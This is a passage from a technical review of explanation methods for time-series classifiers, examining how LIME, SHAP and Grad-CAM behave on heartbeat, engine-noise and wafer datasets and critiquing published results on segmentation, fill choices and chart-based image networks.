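As the weighting gets stricter, the coefficients for two segments that are each sufficient for the label shrink towards 0. This correctly describes the classifier near this beat, because repairing only one of them doesn't change the label. But LIME shows less of the evidence for a label when more segments duplicate it, so a reader who sees two pale segments will probably conclude that neither was evidence, even though each was enough on its own.

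As with Grad-CAM, rescaling then hides the difference: two coefficients of 0.09 come out as red as two of 0.91.

In *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023) search for the smallest group of values that changes the output most when replaced together, so they don't have to split the credit among those values.

SHAP, a close relative of LIME, has the same ambiguity. It also switches segments off and fits a linear model, but it requires that model to match the classifier's output exactly when all segments are on and when all are off. In both cases above, the intercept is then 0 and the two coefficients are 0.5, so even the intercept no longer distinguishes the classifiers. With so few segments, the simplest remedy is to show the user the classifier's outputs for all four masks.

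### Where one segment ends

Software can divide a photograph into patches of similar pixels, which often follow the outlines of objects. A heartbeat recording is one continuous line, so someone has to decide where to cut it into segments.

Cutting the beat into four equal segments gives 24 time steps each, and a border may run through the QRS spike. If the classifier needs the whole spike, LIME divides the credit between the two segments that contain it. If one segment contains both the spike and the stretch after it, LIME gives them the same colour, regardless of which one affected the classification.

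LIMESegment tries to find natural borders with a procedure called NNSegment. According to the Würzburg notes, NNSegment slides a short window along the series and computes the correlation between every pair of windows. It joins a window to the next one along if that is the window it most resembles. Correlation ignores height, so a low flat stretch and a high one can look alike. NNSegment therefore also compares each window's ratio of mean to standard deviation with those of the windows before and after it, and merges the window with the more similar one. Merging stops at the number of segments the user chose.

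Other papers place the segment borders differently. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023), which applies LIME to sensor series, compares equal windows with segments whose borders are chosen to keep the values in each segment as close as possible to its mean. *ShapeX* (2025) learns short typical shapes from the data, then cuts out the parts of a series that match them. Matching shapes seems attractive for a heartbeat, where the meaningful units are waves.

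So far there is little evidence that specialised algorithms for placing segment borders work better than cutting the series into equal lengths. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of cutting a series for SHAP. The number of segments affected the quality of the highlights more than the method of cutting, and equal lengths beat most of the specialised algorithms. Adjusting the scores for segment length also helped consistently. Length matters because a segment of 32 steps with a coefficient of 0.4 looks more important than one of 8 steps with a coefficient of 0.3, even though the shorter segment has three times the effect per time step.

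Users have to pick the number of segments, which is awkward if that number matters most. Skandali (2026), in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*, ran LIMESegment on the same data with different numbers of borders. For one series from each of two datasets, Strawberry and GunPointMaleVersusFemale, the top segment under one setting shared no time step with the top segment under another, even though the classifier and the series were the same.

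Skandali also scored the settings by reversing the top segment in time and measuring the change in the original label's probability. On ECG200 the average change was 0.312 with two borders, 0.191 with four, 0.027 with eight and 0.016 with ten. The test alters less of the beat as the segments get shorter, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean lower quality. Two borders give three segments averaging 32 time steps, while ten give eleven averaging fewer than nine. In Chinatown, a dataset of pedestrian counts with 24 steps per series, 15 borders gave a score of 0.004. Many of those segments must be a single step long, so reversing them changes nothing.

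Skandali's experiment with TSHAP, a variant of SHAP that slides a window along the series, gives a fairer comparison. The test always replaced the top tenth of the time steps with zeros, so window length did not affect how much of the series was changed. The score on ECG200 still ranged from 0.094 with 19-step windows to 0.153 with 5-step windows. On Coffee, a dataset of spectra, it ranged from −0.024 with 3-step windows to 0.339 with 29-step windows. Segment size therefore matters, and the best size differs between datasets.

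### What goes into the gap

LIME greys out patches of a photograph and can leave a word out of a text. A classifier that takes 96 measurements needs a number for each one, so LIME can only "remove" a heartbeat's T wave by replacing its measurements with other values.

Filling a switched-off segment with zeros is the obvious choice, but it is rarely neutral. If the archive has scaled each beat to a mean of 0, as it has for most UCR series, the zeros draw a flat line at the beat's mean height. Suppose a toy beat has the values 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 0, 0 before scaling, where 5 is the spike and 2, 3 is the T wave. The heart's resting line is at 0 and the mean is 1, so filling the three steps after the spike with the mean lifts them above the resting line by a fifth of the spike's height. The fill is intended to remove information, but it adds a raised stretch between the QRS complex and the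 T wave, which cardiologists recognize as a classic sign of a heart attack.

A flat fill can also hide evidence. Flattened T waves are a common sign of ischaemia. If a classifier labels a beat ischaemic because its T wave is flat, replacing the T wave with a flat line barely changes the output, so the segment gets a coefficient near 0 even though the label depended on it. On a normal beat, the same fill creates a flat T wave, the probability of "normal" drops, and the segment is highlighted. The highlights would suggest that the classifier uses the T wave in normal beats but not in ischaemic ones.

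Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, list six kinds of fill for a framework built on SHAP:

- zero;
- the average of all series at the same time step;
- the average of all values in all series;
- random noise with the mean and spread typical of that time step;
- random noise with the mean and spread of the whole dataset;
- the corresponding stretch of another, randomly chosen series.

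They point out that replacing a segment with zeros can produce large jumps at its edges. This matters for heartbeats because a classifier may respond to any steep climb as it does to a QRS spike. Replacing the segment with the dataset's average at each time step gives a more realistic curve. But if most beats in the dataset are healthy, the average looks healthy too, so the highlights show where a beat differs from a typical healthy one.

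Replacing a segment with a stretch of another real series avoids values that no heart would produce, though the joins may still be abrupt. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that the scores then show how the classifier distinguishes the series from the chosen replacement, and may miss parts that were responsible for the label. For example, replacing an ischaemic beat's T wave with one from another ischaemic beat barely changes the output. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average over several replacements. LEFTIST, an early adaptation of LIME by Guillemé and colleagues, offered straight-line interpolation, a constant and stretches of other series as replacements. According to Skandali's summary, the real stretches worked best overall.

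LIMESegment builds the fill for a switched-off segment from the beat itself. It breaks the series down into frequencies over time, picks one that persists throughout, and turns it back into a curve. Richards (2023), in *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection*, describes the chosen frequency as the strongest and least variable. This makes sense for a signal with a steady background, such as an engine's hum, but is less convincing for a single heartbeat, where nearly everything is an event and there may be no background.

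A generative model trained on real data can instead fill the gap with plausible values. Meng and colleagues do this for time series, arguing that a classifier's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data may not reflect what it learned. On images, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) replaces LIME's grey patches with generated content and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. POMELO, by Ademi and colleagues, goes further and lets the generator vary the whole input. However, a generator trained mostly on healthy beats will tend to fill gaps with healthy-looking segments, even in abnormal beats.

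Fidelity measures how well the surrogate imitates the classifier on the altered copies, so the best score doesn't settle which fill to use. If a crude fill makes the classifier behave in a simple way, a linear model will imitate it easily, and the score will be high even for copies that no patient could have produced. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024), in *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*, tested a method similar to LIME on an FCN, with a surrogate that uses rises, falls, peaks and troughs in place of segments. Fidelity was 0.76 with zeros and 0.67 with means on ECG200, and 0.64 with zeros and 0.44 with means on GunPoint. They take this as a sign that zeros may be better, but the higher scores could also mean that zeros make the classifier easier to imitate.

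### Which copies count as near

The weighting needs a distance, which can be computed between masks, so that switching off any segment counts the same. It can also be computed between the filled copy and the original beat, in which case switching off the QRS spike moves the copy much further than switching off a flat stretch.

DIANNA, a software package for explaining classifiers, compares the series themselves, using cosine distance by default and offering Euclidean and dynamic time warping distances as alternatives. If switched-off segments are replaced with zeros, the cosine similarity between a copy and the original is the square root of the fraction of the original's sum of squares that remains in the copy. If the QRS segment holds 84 per cent of that sum, removing it leaves a similarity of 0.4, while removing a segment with 4 per cent leaves 0.98. The copies that test the most prominent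 part of the beat therefore get the least weight.

LIMESegment uses dynamic time warping, which can match a time step in one series with an earlier or later one in the other. The series 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0, 3, 0, 0 have a Euclidean distance of about 4.2 but a warping distance of 0, because warping matches the two spikes. Whether the two series should count as the same depends on the application, since in a heartbeat a delayed wave can itself be a finding.

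The benefit of warping is not obvious, because LIME fills each gap in place and so its copies are already aligned with the original. But warping can always match the series step by step, so it never gives a larger distance than the Euclidean one computed from the same differences. With the same σ, distant copies therefore keep at least as much weight as they would under Euclidean distance. This may be why LIMESegment's weighting avoids the vanishing scores that affect older versions of LIME, a benefit Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit to it in *InteDisUX*.

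### Four adaptations and their results

The four best-known adaptations differ on these questions. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) built *TS-MULE* for forecasting, where the model predicts a number instead of a class probability.

| Method | Segments | Fill | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFTIST | Equal lengths | Interpolation, a constant, or part of another series | As in LIME |
| timeXplain | Equal lengths | Six options | As in SHAP |
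| TS-MULE | Equal lengths, lengths that grow over time, or four data-driven methods | Three strategies | As in LIME |
| LIMESegment | NNSegment | A persistent frequency of the same series | Dynamic time warping |

Schlegel and colleagues tested their segmentations by overwriting the highest-scoring time steps and comparing the damage to the forecast with the damage from overwriting random steps. A score of 1 means no better than random. Equal segments did well on air-quality inputs of 24 steps. On traffic inputs of 72 steps, cutting where a stretch's distance to its closest match in the series changes abruptly worked better. This method scored 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one, but only 0.18, well below random, for a plain deep network. The researchers suspect that the plain network itself caused the low score, because its forecasts were much worse than the other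 two networks' forecasts.

timeXplain has a useful result on GunPoint, where two classifiers gave the same correct label for different reasons. A classifier based on shapelets responded mostly to the absence of a dip as the actor lowered the arm. WEASEL, which counts recurring patterns, responded mainly to the draw. LIME and SHAP can make this comparison between any two classifiers, whereas CAM could only compare networks with the right ending. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that switching time segments off assumes that the classifier decides by patterns in time. For classifiers that use the frequencies in a series, or its mean and spread, they provide ways of switching those off instead.

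Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperforms the earlier adaptations on various tasks. Tran and colleagues reran it on 12 UCR datasets with the same two measures, averaging over five kinds of neural network. They compared it with LEFTIST and with a method by Neves and colleagues that also uses equal segments. They measured faithfulness by reversing the top segment, as Skandali did, and robustness by checking how stable the highlights were under added noise.

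| Method on ECG200 | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| LEFTIST | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Neves and colleagues | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| LIMESegment | 0.179 | 0.780 |

LIMESegment had the best faithfulness of the three on 10 of the 12 datasets and the best robustness on 11. On the heartbeat dataset ECG200, it clearly improved robustness but lost on faithfulness, though by less than the variation between the networks.

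Reversal is a poor test for this dataset. A flat stretch that sits too high stays too high when reversed, so a correct highlight on it would score close to zero. The method Tran and colleagues propose scored 0.666 on ECG200, but it had an advantage on this measure because it starts from small equal segments and merges neighbours only if the reversal score does not fall.

### Two runs, two maps

Because LIME draws its masks at random, a second run on the same beat gives slightly different coefficients. In the two-segment example, with equal weights and 100 random masks, each coefficient typically differs from its true value of 0.5 by about 0.05. With 1,000 masks, the typical error is about 0.016. The two segments are equally important, so chance decides which one gets the larger coefficient. A map that shows only the top segment may therefore highlight the spike in one run and the T wave in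 the next.

More masks make the errors smaller. In *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients for images settle around a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, and they give a formula for it. If every copy has equal weight and a fair coin decides each entry of the mask, the limit for each part is the mean output with that part on minus the mean output with it off, as in the two-segment example. Their proof does not require the parts of the image to be connected patches, so it should also cover a series, treated as an image one pixel high, if the segments and fill are fixed and the weights depend only on the mask. LIMESegment's weights, however, depend on the shape of the beat, and according to the Würzburg notes, no theoretical analysis of LIMESegment exists.

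Convergence only means that repeated runs give the same result. In the two-segment example with equal weights, that result is 0.5 and 0.5 whichever logic the classifier follows.

The weighting affects stability too. Ribeiro and colleagues expected it to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, since distant copies count for little. Tran and colleagues warn of the opposite effect, because with many segments almost every random copy is distant. The image version of LIME uses 50 patches by default, so switching each off with a coin flip would remove about 25 from a typical copy. If nearly all the weights are tiny, the few closer copies determine the result, and ridge regression's pull towards zero can outweigh the data. The scores then shrink and settle slowly. The scores can also vanish if every copy falls into the same class as the original, as in one example from Chinatown, because the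 surrogate then has no change in class to fit.

The fill can also make the highlights vary. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) kept the series fixed and, ten times per dataset, changed only the set of background series from which several SHAP-based methods drew their fill. KernelSHAP, the standard version, gave the least consistent highlights, and methods that score whole segments were mostly more consistent. Repeated runs with the same background set would not show this variation.

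When a heartbeat is divided into only a few segments, LIME can use every possible mask instead of a random sample. Tran and colleagues point out that LIMESegment with three segments has only eight different masks, and because it fills switched-off segments the same way each time, its 100 copies contain at most eight different series. They object that this is too little data for the surrogate to learn from. But switching three segments on and off can't produce any other series, so running the classifier once on each of the eight removes the sampling error. Even ten segments have only 1,024 masks, about as many as the 1,000 copies that image LIME draws by default. With three segments, the eight outputs would also show whether the classifier needed one abnormal segment or two, which can't be read from the coefficients.

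## FordA and Wafer: both methods on line plots given to an image network

In the GunPoint and heartbeat examples, every highlight belonged to a measurement. In *XAI for time-series classification leveraging image highlight methods*, Makridis, Fatouros and colleagues (2023) instead drew each series as a grey line plot, trained an image network on the plots, and highlighted them with Grad-CAM and LIME as one would highlight photographs. The explanations were meant for factory operators without data-science training, and the researchers chose line plots as the most comprehensive way to show a series.

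FordA and Wafer are both UCR datasets. A FordA series contains 500 measurements of engine noise, and the classifier decides whether part of a car shows a certain symptom. A Wafer series contains 152 readings from one sensor while a machine processes a silicon wafer for chip production, and the classifier labels the series "normal" or "abnormal". Only 10.7 per cent of the Wafer training series are abnormal.

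### Two networks and one label

A plain dense network takes the measurements as a list of numbers, and a convolutional network takes the plot as an image. The convolutional network slides 3-by-3-pixel filters over the image, keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, and flattens the feature maps. Grad-CAM can misplace the evidence on any network that flattens its feature maps, including this one.

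Makridis and colleagues call the numeric network the teacher and the image network the student. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs and then works alone. But their combined model takes both the numbers and the plot, and they give no formula for what the student learns from the teacher. This model is easiest to think of as a single model with two inputs.

Makridis and colleagues report these averages over ten training runs. Precision is the share of series predicted to be in a class that actually belong to it.

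| Measure | Numeric network | Image network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, accuracy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| FordA, precision for class 0 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| FordA, precision for class 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Wafer, accuracy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wafer, precision for class 1 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

Adding the plot to the numbers raised accuracy on FordA by one percentage point, but that gain is hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy varies between runs. On Wafer, accuracy from the numbers alone was already too high for the plot to improve it.

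Makridis and colleagues conclude that their model outperforms existing methods, but they cite an older method with 96.54 per cent accuracy on FordA. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, reached 93.56 per cent with a ResNet that takes only the numbers. A network without plots would therefore be more accurate on FordA, and easier to explain because a standard ResNet allows an exact class activation map.

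The plots were also expensive. An epoch in this table is one pass through the training data:

| Dataset label in the paper | Network | Training time (seconds) | Epochs | Training data in memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Numeric | 31 | 67 | 1.16 |
| FordA | Image | 643 | 76 | 1,148.44 |
| FordA | Combined | 5,106 | 102 | 1,149.6 |
| Wafer | Numeric | 186 | 300 | 13.74 |
| Wafer | Image | 3,539 | 300 | 4,135.52 |
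| Wafer | Combined | 3,048 | 257 | 4,149.26 |

The two dataset labels are almost certainly swapped. *VTBench* (Venkatesan, Chen and Liu, 2026), a comparison of chart-based classifiers on 31 UCR datasets, lists 1,000 training series for Wafer. At 152 steps each and 8 bytes per number, they take up 1.16 MB, the size printed for FordA. The 13.74 MB printed for Wafer would hold about 3,600 series of 500 steps, which fits FordA.

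The memory figures also imply pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The paper gives the size as 224 by 244 with one value, which may be a mistake. FordA's plots took up about 300 times as much memory as its measurements. The combined model took 16 times as long to train on FordA as the numeric network if the training times belong with the memory figures, or 165 times as long if the labels are right as printed. Prediction times hardly differed.

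### Which model the highlight explains

Both highlighting methods colour the plot, so they can only show what the image part did. The combined label also depends on the numbers.

Suppose the model adds its two parts' scores for "symptom present", with the numbers contributing 3 and the plot −0.5. The plot's −0.5 might be the sum of +1 from one region and −1.5 from another. Grad-CAM would remove the negative region and rescale the positive one to the brightest red. An operator would then see the label "symptom present" next to a bright red patch of the curve, even though the plot as a whole lowered that label's score and the label was chosen because of the numbers.

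Making maps from the image network alone doesn't solve this, because it is a different classifier from the combined model. On FordA it was right for 73 per cent of the test series, compared with 85 per cent for the combined model. The two therefore disagreed on at least 12 per cent of the series and, as there are only two classes, at most 42 per cent. For each of those series, a map for the image network's label would give the operator a justification for the opposite label to the combined model's.

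A student trained to imitate a teacher may still disagree with it, or agree for different reasons. According to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), students often predict very differently from their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) proposes training the student to match the teacher's highlight maps as well as its outputs. This method can't be applied directly to Makridis and colleagues' design, because their teacher doesn't take an image as input and has no feature maps for Grad-CAM to use.

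One could explain the combined model by running LIME on both inputs together. For each copy, one would replace a segment of the measurements, redraw the plot from the altered numbers, and give the model both. A quicker check would be to pair each series' numbers with another series' plot and count how often the model's label changes. If it rarely changes, users can learn little about the decision from a highlight on the plot.

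On Wafer, the image network alone has an accuracy that rounds to 1.0, so a factory could easily avoid the problem by dropping the numeric part. The highlights would then come from the model that makes the decision.

### 500 measurements in 224 columns

If a FordA curve fills the width of a picture 224 pixels wide, each column of pixels covers about 2.2 time steps. Plotting software usually leaves margins. If they take up a quarter of the width, each of the remaining 168 columns covers about three time steps.

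Jugel, Jerzak and colleagues (2014) prove in *M4* that a two-colour line chart depends only on the first, last, lowest and highest measurement in each pixel column. With two or three FordA measurements per column, few drop out entirely, but the chart shows their timing less clearly. If a column contains the values 2 and then 8, the line paints a vertical bar between those heights. The values 8 and then 2 would paint the same bar, and only the joins to the neighbouring columns can reveal the order.

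Plotting also rounds the measurements. If a series runs from −3 to 3, each of the 224 rows of pixels covers about 0.03. *From Images to Signals* (2025) compares eight ways of turning series into pictures and finds that only two, both heat maps, preserve the original values in the pixels.

Pooling makes Grad-CAM's maps even coarser. Each pooling layer halves the width of the feature maps, so after three pooling layers they would be 28 cells wide, and each cell would cover about 18 time steps.

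FordA is especially poorly suited to highlights along a time axis. Rezaei and Liu show that the evidence for a network trained on it is concentrated in a few frequencies, while highlights for the same network are scattered over time. Each cycle of a vibration with a period of four time steps would span less than two pixel columns of the plot, so the peaks would merge into a solid band. If the vibration runs through the whole recording, there is no single correct place on the curve to highlight.

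To solve this, Rezaei and Liu represent the series by its frequencies and add a step that converts them back into measurements before they reach the trained network. The network's answers stay the same, but any highlighting method can now score frequencies instead of points in time. LIME could do the same for an image network by removing frequencies and redrawing the plot.

Crowding may contribute to the image network's 73 per cent on FordA, since Wafer's 152 steps fit easily into 224 columns, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Venkatesan and colleagues' best chart-only network also scored higher on Wafer (0.997) than on FordB (0.782), a sister dataset of FordA with the same length. Purely numeric methods scored between 0.805 and 0.974 on FordB. Venkatesan and colleagues observe that long series saturate a plot, but when they enlarged the pictures from 128 by 128 pixels to 256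 by 256, average accuracy on series of more than 400 steps barely changed, from 0.730 to 0.726.

### Highlights on blank paper

Most of a line plot is white background. If FordA's line covers 20 pixels in each column, it fills 9 per cent of the picture.

A highlight well above the line marks a value that the engine did not produce at that moment. It may appear there because the receptive field reaches down to the line, because software stretched a coarse map over the picture, or because the network used the empty space itself. The colour alone doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

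Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that image networks use the absence of a feature as evidence. In one network, the lack of another breed's snout was evidence for "Irish setter". This is hard to see in ordinary highlight maps because they can only mark what is in the picture. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the map for a class on pictures from other classes and look for negative scores. For Wafer, one would compute the map for "normal" on the plot of an abnormal wafer. If the absence of a spike is evidence for "normal", the spike should get a negative score, provided the software keeps negative values.

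### What LIME cuts up and paints over

By default, LIME divides a picture with quickshift, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels. It then fills each switched-off superpixel with its own mean colour. This works badly on a line plot, because a superpixel that is all white or all line already has its mean colour, and switching it off changes nothing. If quickshift traced the line perfectly, all of LIME's copies would be identical to the original, and every coefficient would be 0 whichever parts of the plot the network used.

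*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports that LIME also works poorly with such fills on photographs. In a picture labelled "band-aid", LIME did not rank the sticking plaster first with any of eight simple colour fills. The paper also notes that the shape of a superpixel can reveal its content. This can happen on a plot, where a line-shaped superpixel is still visible as a line after it is painted pale grey.

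White fill would at least remove the line, but blank superpixels would look the same on or off. LIME therefore could not measure whether the network used the empty space, and any colour on those superpixels would be mostly noise.

Many superpixels contain a piece of line and a lot of background. If 50 of 1,000 pixels are black and the rest white, the default fill replaces all 1,000 with a very pale grey. The line vanishes, so LIME can measure the effect of removing it, but the resulting highlight covers mostly background.

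Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, found that small marks can get lost in this way on scanned documents, which are also mostly blank. Their network often relied on small printed identification codes. When they gave LIME the text boxes found by character-recognition software, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the code with its surroundings.

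Superpixel highlights were also less stable. The rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.43 for quickshift superpixels and 0.98 for a plain grid of 4 by 4 cells, though some of the difference comes from the grid having fewer regions to score. For a line plot, the natural equivalent of a text box is a vertical strip covering a run of time steps. With these strips, LIME on a picture would score the same units as LIME on segments of the series.

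Superpixels also split long patterns. *What does LIME really see in images?* considers a detector that responds only if an entire shape is present. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p − 1). The coefficient is about 0.5 for two superpixels and about 0.002 for ten, so a vibration running across the whole plot could determine the classification but barely be coloured in LIME's explanation.

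Painting over parts of the line also breaks it, and the network trained only on unbroken lines. If the line crosses 20 superpixels and LIME paints over each one with probability one half, about one altered copy in a million keeps the line whole.

Such damage can push a network towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that recognised a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. If gaps in the line pushed the Wafer network towards "abnormal" wherever they fell, LIME would show every piece of the line as supporting "normal", simply because keeping that piece avoids a gap.

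*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that convolutional networks cannot skip a masked region, because their filters slide over the whole picture. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and can leave some out. This advantage is lost if the patches are blackened instead, as was done with the tumour network, which was a vision transformer.

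Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by adding a small linear correction to the network's outputs. But they fit the correction so that each masked picture gets the label of the intact one, even when the mask hides the decisive part. For plots, it seems better to change the measurements and redraw the line. This keeps the line whole, although the choice of substitute values still matters, as it does for any series.

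### From pixels back to time steps

To compare a highlighted plot with highlights from a numeric network, one has to reduce it to one score per time step. Take a map with three columns and four rows, in which the bold scores lie on the line:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | **0.4** | 0.1 |
| Third | **0.1** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.2 | **0.6** |
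| Sum of the column | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Largest score in the column | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Score on the line | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Adding up the scores in each column gives column 2 as the most important moment, taking each column's largest score gives column 1, and using the score on the line gives column 3. All three methods are reasonable, so anyone who reports a "most important moment" from a plot should name the method used.

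Column sums seem the best default because they keep the map's total, which is 2.7 here. With LIME, one would first divide each superpixel's coefficient by its number of pixels so that large superpixels don't count for more. Every time step in a column then gets the same score.

The sums also don't show whether the colour lay on the line or in the blank space, but one can report that separately. In the example, the scores on the line total 1.1 and those off it total 1.6, so 59 per cent of the highlight lies on blank space. If a map of FordA showed a similar share, a colour bar along the time axis would give a false impression of precision.

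### The published highlights

Makridis and colleagues leave their maps in two dimensions and show a few examples. In the LIME maps, green superpixels raise the probability of the predicted class and red ones lower it. In one caption, they point out red areas that "seem not relevant to the predicted class".

In the paper's colour scheme, red marks evidence against the class, and a superpixel with no influence should have a coefficient near 0. The paper may mean that the red areas look irrelevant to a person, which would make the map implausible but not necessarily unfaithful. The network may have used those areas, or the red may come from broken lines or LIME's random sampling. Running LIME again with new random masks would show whether the red areas are stable. Changing those stretches of the series and redrawing the plot would show whether they affect the label.

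The Grad-CAM examples show heat maps from the last convolutional layer, both beside the plot and laid over it. Makridis and colleagues describe the highlighted areas as the parts of the image the model focused on. They did not test this by changing those areas, and they call their assessment of the highlights qualitative. All the numbers they report concern the labels and the resources used for training.

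They also did not test the highlights with operators, although they warn that people without technical training may find such explanations hard to understand. As next steps, they suggest turning the highlights into text and having people inspect the figures and give feedback.

### The case for plots

Software can lay scores from a network that takes numbers as input over a line plot, as Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did for GunPoint. Operators' familiarity with line plots is therefore not enough reason on its own to give the network plots as input.

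A better argument for making the plot the input is that an image network can use only what the drawing shows, so an operator looking at the same picture could in principle find whatever the network relied on. A numeric network may rely on differences too small to show up on any plot, in which case a highlight would mark a stretch of curve where a person can find nothing unusual. Restricting the classifier to visible evidence did not measurably reduce accuracy on Wafer, but on FordA it lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points compared with the numeric network.

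Venkatesan and colleagues add that chart-only networks do well on some smaller datasets, but overall they recommend using charts alongside the raw numbers rather than in place of them. Combining the two makes the highlights harder to interpret, because a map of the chart covers only one of the model's two inputs.

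## The same series drawn as a line, area, bar and scatter chart

The FordA and Wafer networks received only line plots. An area chart of the same series would fill the space under the line, a bar chart would draw a bar for each measurement, and a scatter chart would draw each measurement as an unconnected dot. The four charts show the same measurements with different pixels, so a highlight may mark something that exists in only one type of chart.

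Sooraj, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VEIL*, drew every series from 31 UCR datasets as a line, area, bar and scatter chart at 128 by 128 pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network on each style, with identical training settings. The four styles' accuracies, averaged over the datasets, were within 0.023 of each other.

Chart style makes little difference on average, but it can make a large difference on a single dataset. Ni and colleagues cite a comparison in which line plots gave better classification than scatter plots. Venkatesan and colleagues found the reverse on Computers, a dataset of energy readings, where scatter charts reached accuracies of 0.84 to 0.88, line charts 0.76 to 0.80 and area charts 0.64 to 0.69.

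Sooraj and colleagues compared the networks' internal features, because even equal accuracy would not prove that the networks had learned the same thing. They use the term "visual encoding hijacking" for networks whose features vary more with the drawing style than with the class.

### Comparing the features of two networks

Their first measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Two networks process the same test series, each in its own drawing style. The features of each network go into a table with one row per series and one column per feature, and each column is shifted to a mean of 0. For the resulting tables X and Y,

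CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two networks have the same pattern of similarities between series, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common.

Suppose each network has one feature, and the first network gives four series the values 1, 1, −1, −1. If a second network gives them 2, 2, −2, −2, it separates the same pairs, and CKA is 8² / (4 × 16) = 1. If it gives them 1, 1, −2, 0, CKA is 4² / (4 × 6) = 0.67, and if it gives them 1, −1, 1, −1, CKA is 0.

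Feature similarity between pairs of chart styles, measured by CKA, was about 0.89 to 0.98 on Wine, a dataset of spectra, and 0.44 to 0.69 on FordB, a dataset of engine noise. GunPoint and Yoga fell in between. On those two, area and bar charts gave similar features (0.86 to 0.96), while line and scatter charts gave less similar ones (0.67 to 0.79).

The area and bar charts match because they look almost the same when drawn. GunPoint has 150 time steps and Yoga has 426, but the picture is only 128 pixels wide, so the bars are narrower than a pixel and merge into a filled shape. The same is true of at least 27 of the 31 datasets.

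The contrast between Wine and FordB is harder to interpret. Sooraj and colleagues attribute it to complexity and call FordB a multi-class dataset, but Venkatesan and colleagues list two classes for FordB, the same as for Wine. More seriously, the Wine networks had not learned to tell the two classes apart. The best style scored 50 per cent on equally common classes, so the high similarity cannot come from the networks having learned the same distinction.

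Small test sets also inflate CKA. For unrelated random features, it is roughly d / (d + n), where d is the number of features and n the number of series. With 64 features, that is about 0.5 for Wine's 54 test series and 0.07 for FordB's 810. Trained features usually vary in only a few directions, which makes the bias smaller, but the baseline still differs between the two datasets.

A useful baseline would be the CKA between two networks trained on the *same* chart style from different random starting weights. It would also be below 1, and without it nobody can tell how much of FordB's gap is due to the chart style.

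Sooraj and colleagues also plotted the features with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together, and found that they clustered by chart style. These clusters are weaker evidence than they seem, because separately trained networks need not store the same information in the same feature. Two networks trained on identical line charts could also form separate clusters.

### Carrying features over to another style

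In the second test, a linear probe, the researchers froze a network trained on one chart style and checked whether a simple linear classifier could still use its features to tell the classes apart when the style changed. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, accuracy across styles was 0.64 to 0.94. On Yoga, it was 0.99 to 1.00 within a style but only 0.55 to 0.76 across styles. The lowest score was barely above the 0.54 expected from always guessing the more common class.

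The Yoga figures conflict with other results. Elsewhere in the paper, the best Yoga network has an accuracy of 49.8 per cent. Venkatesan and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, got 80 to 83 per cent with each of the four styles. The researchers may have tested the probe on the same series they fitted it to, which would explain the near-perfect scores, but this is a guess. Until someone resolves the conflict, the gap between 1.00 and 0.55 is poor evidence of how much the style matters.

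To compare datasets, Sooraj and colleagues subtract the mean accuracy across styles from 1 and call the result an encoding sensitivity index. The index is high when features fail to transfer across styles, but also when the features were poor to begin with. Beef, a food dataset with five equally common classes, scores 0.806, which corresponds to an accuracy of 19.4 per cent, about what guessing would give. Adiac, which has 37 classes, has the highest index, 0.883. The researchers observe that sensitivity rises more with the number of classes than with the length of the series, but the index would rise with the number of classes even if style had no effect, because the task gets harder.

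### Signal or drawing?

In the third test, Sooraj and colleagues damaged the marks typical of each style by blurring line and area charts, merging neighbouring bars, and fading the dots of scatter charts. Accuracy fell least for bar charts, by 0.03. The researchers suggest that bar-chart networks rely less on fine detail. But if most bars had already merged at this resolution, merging them would change little.

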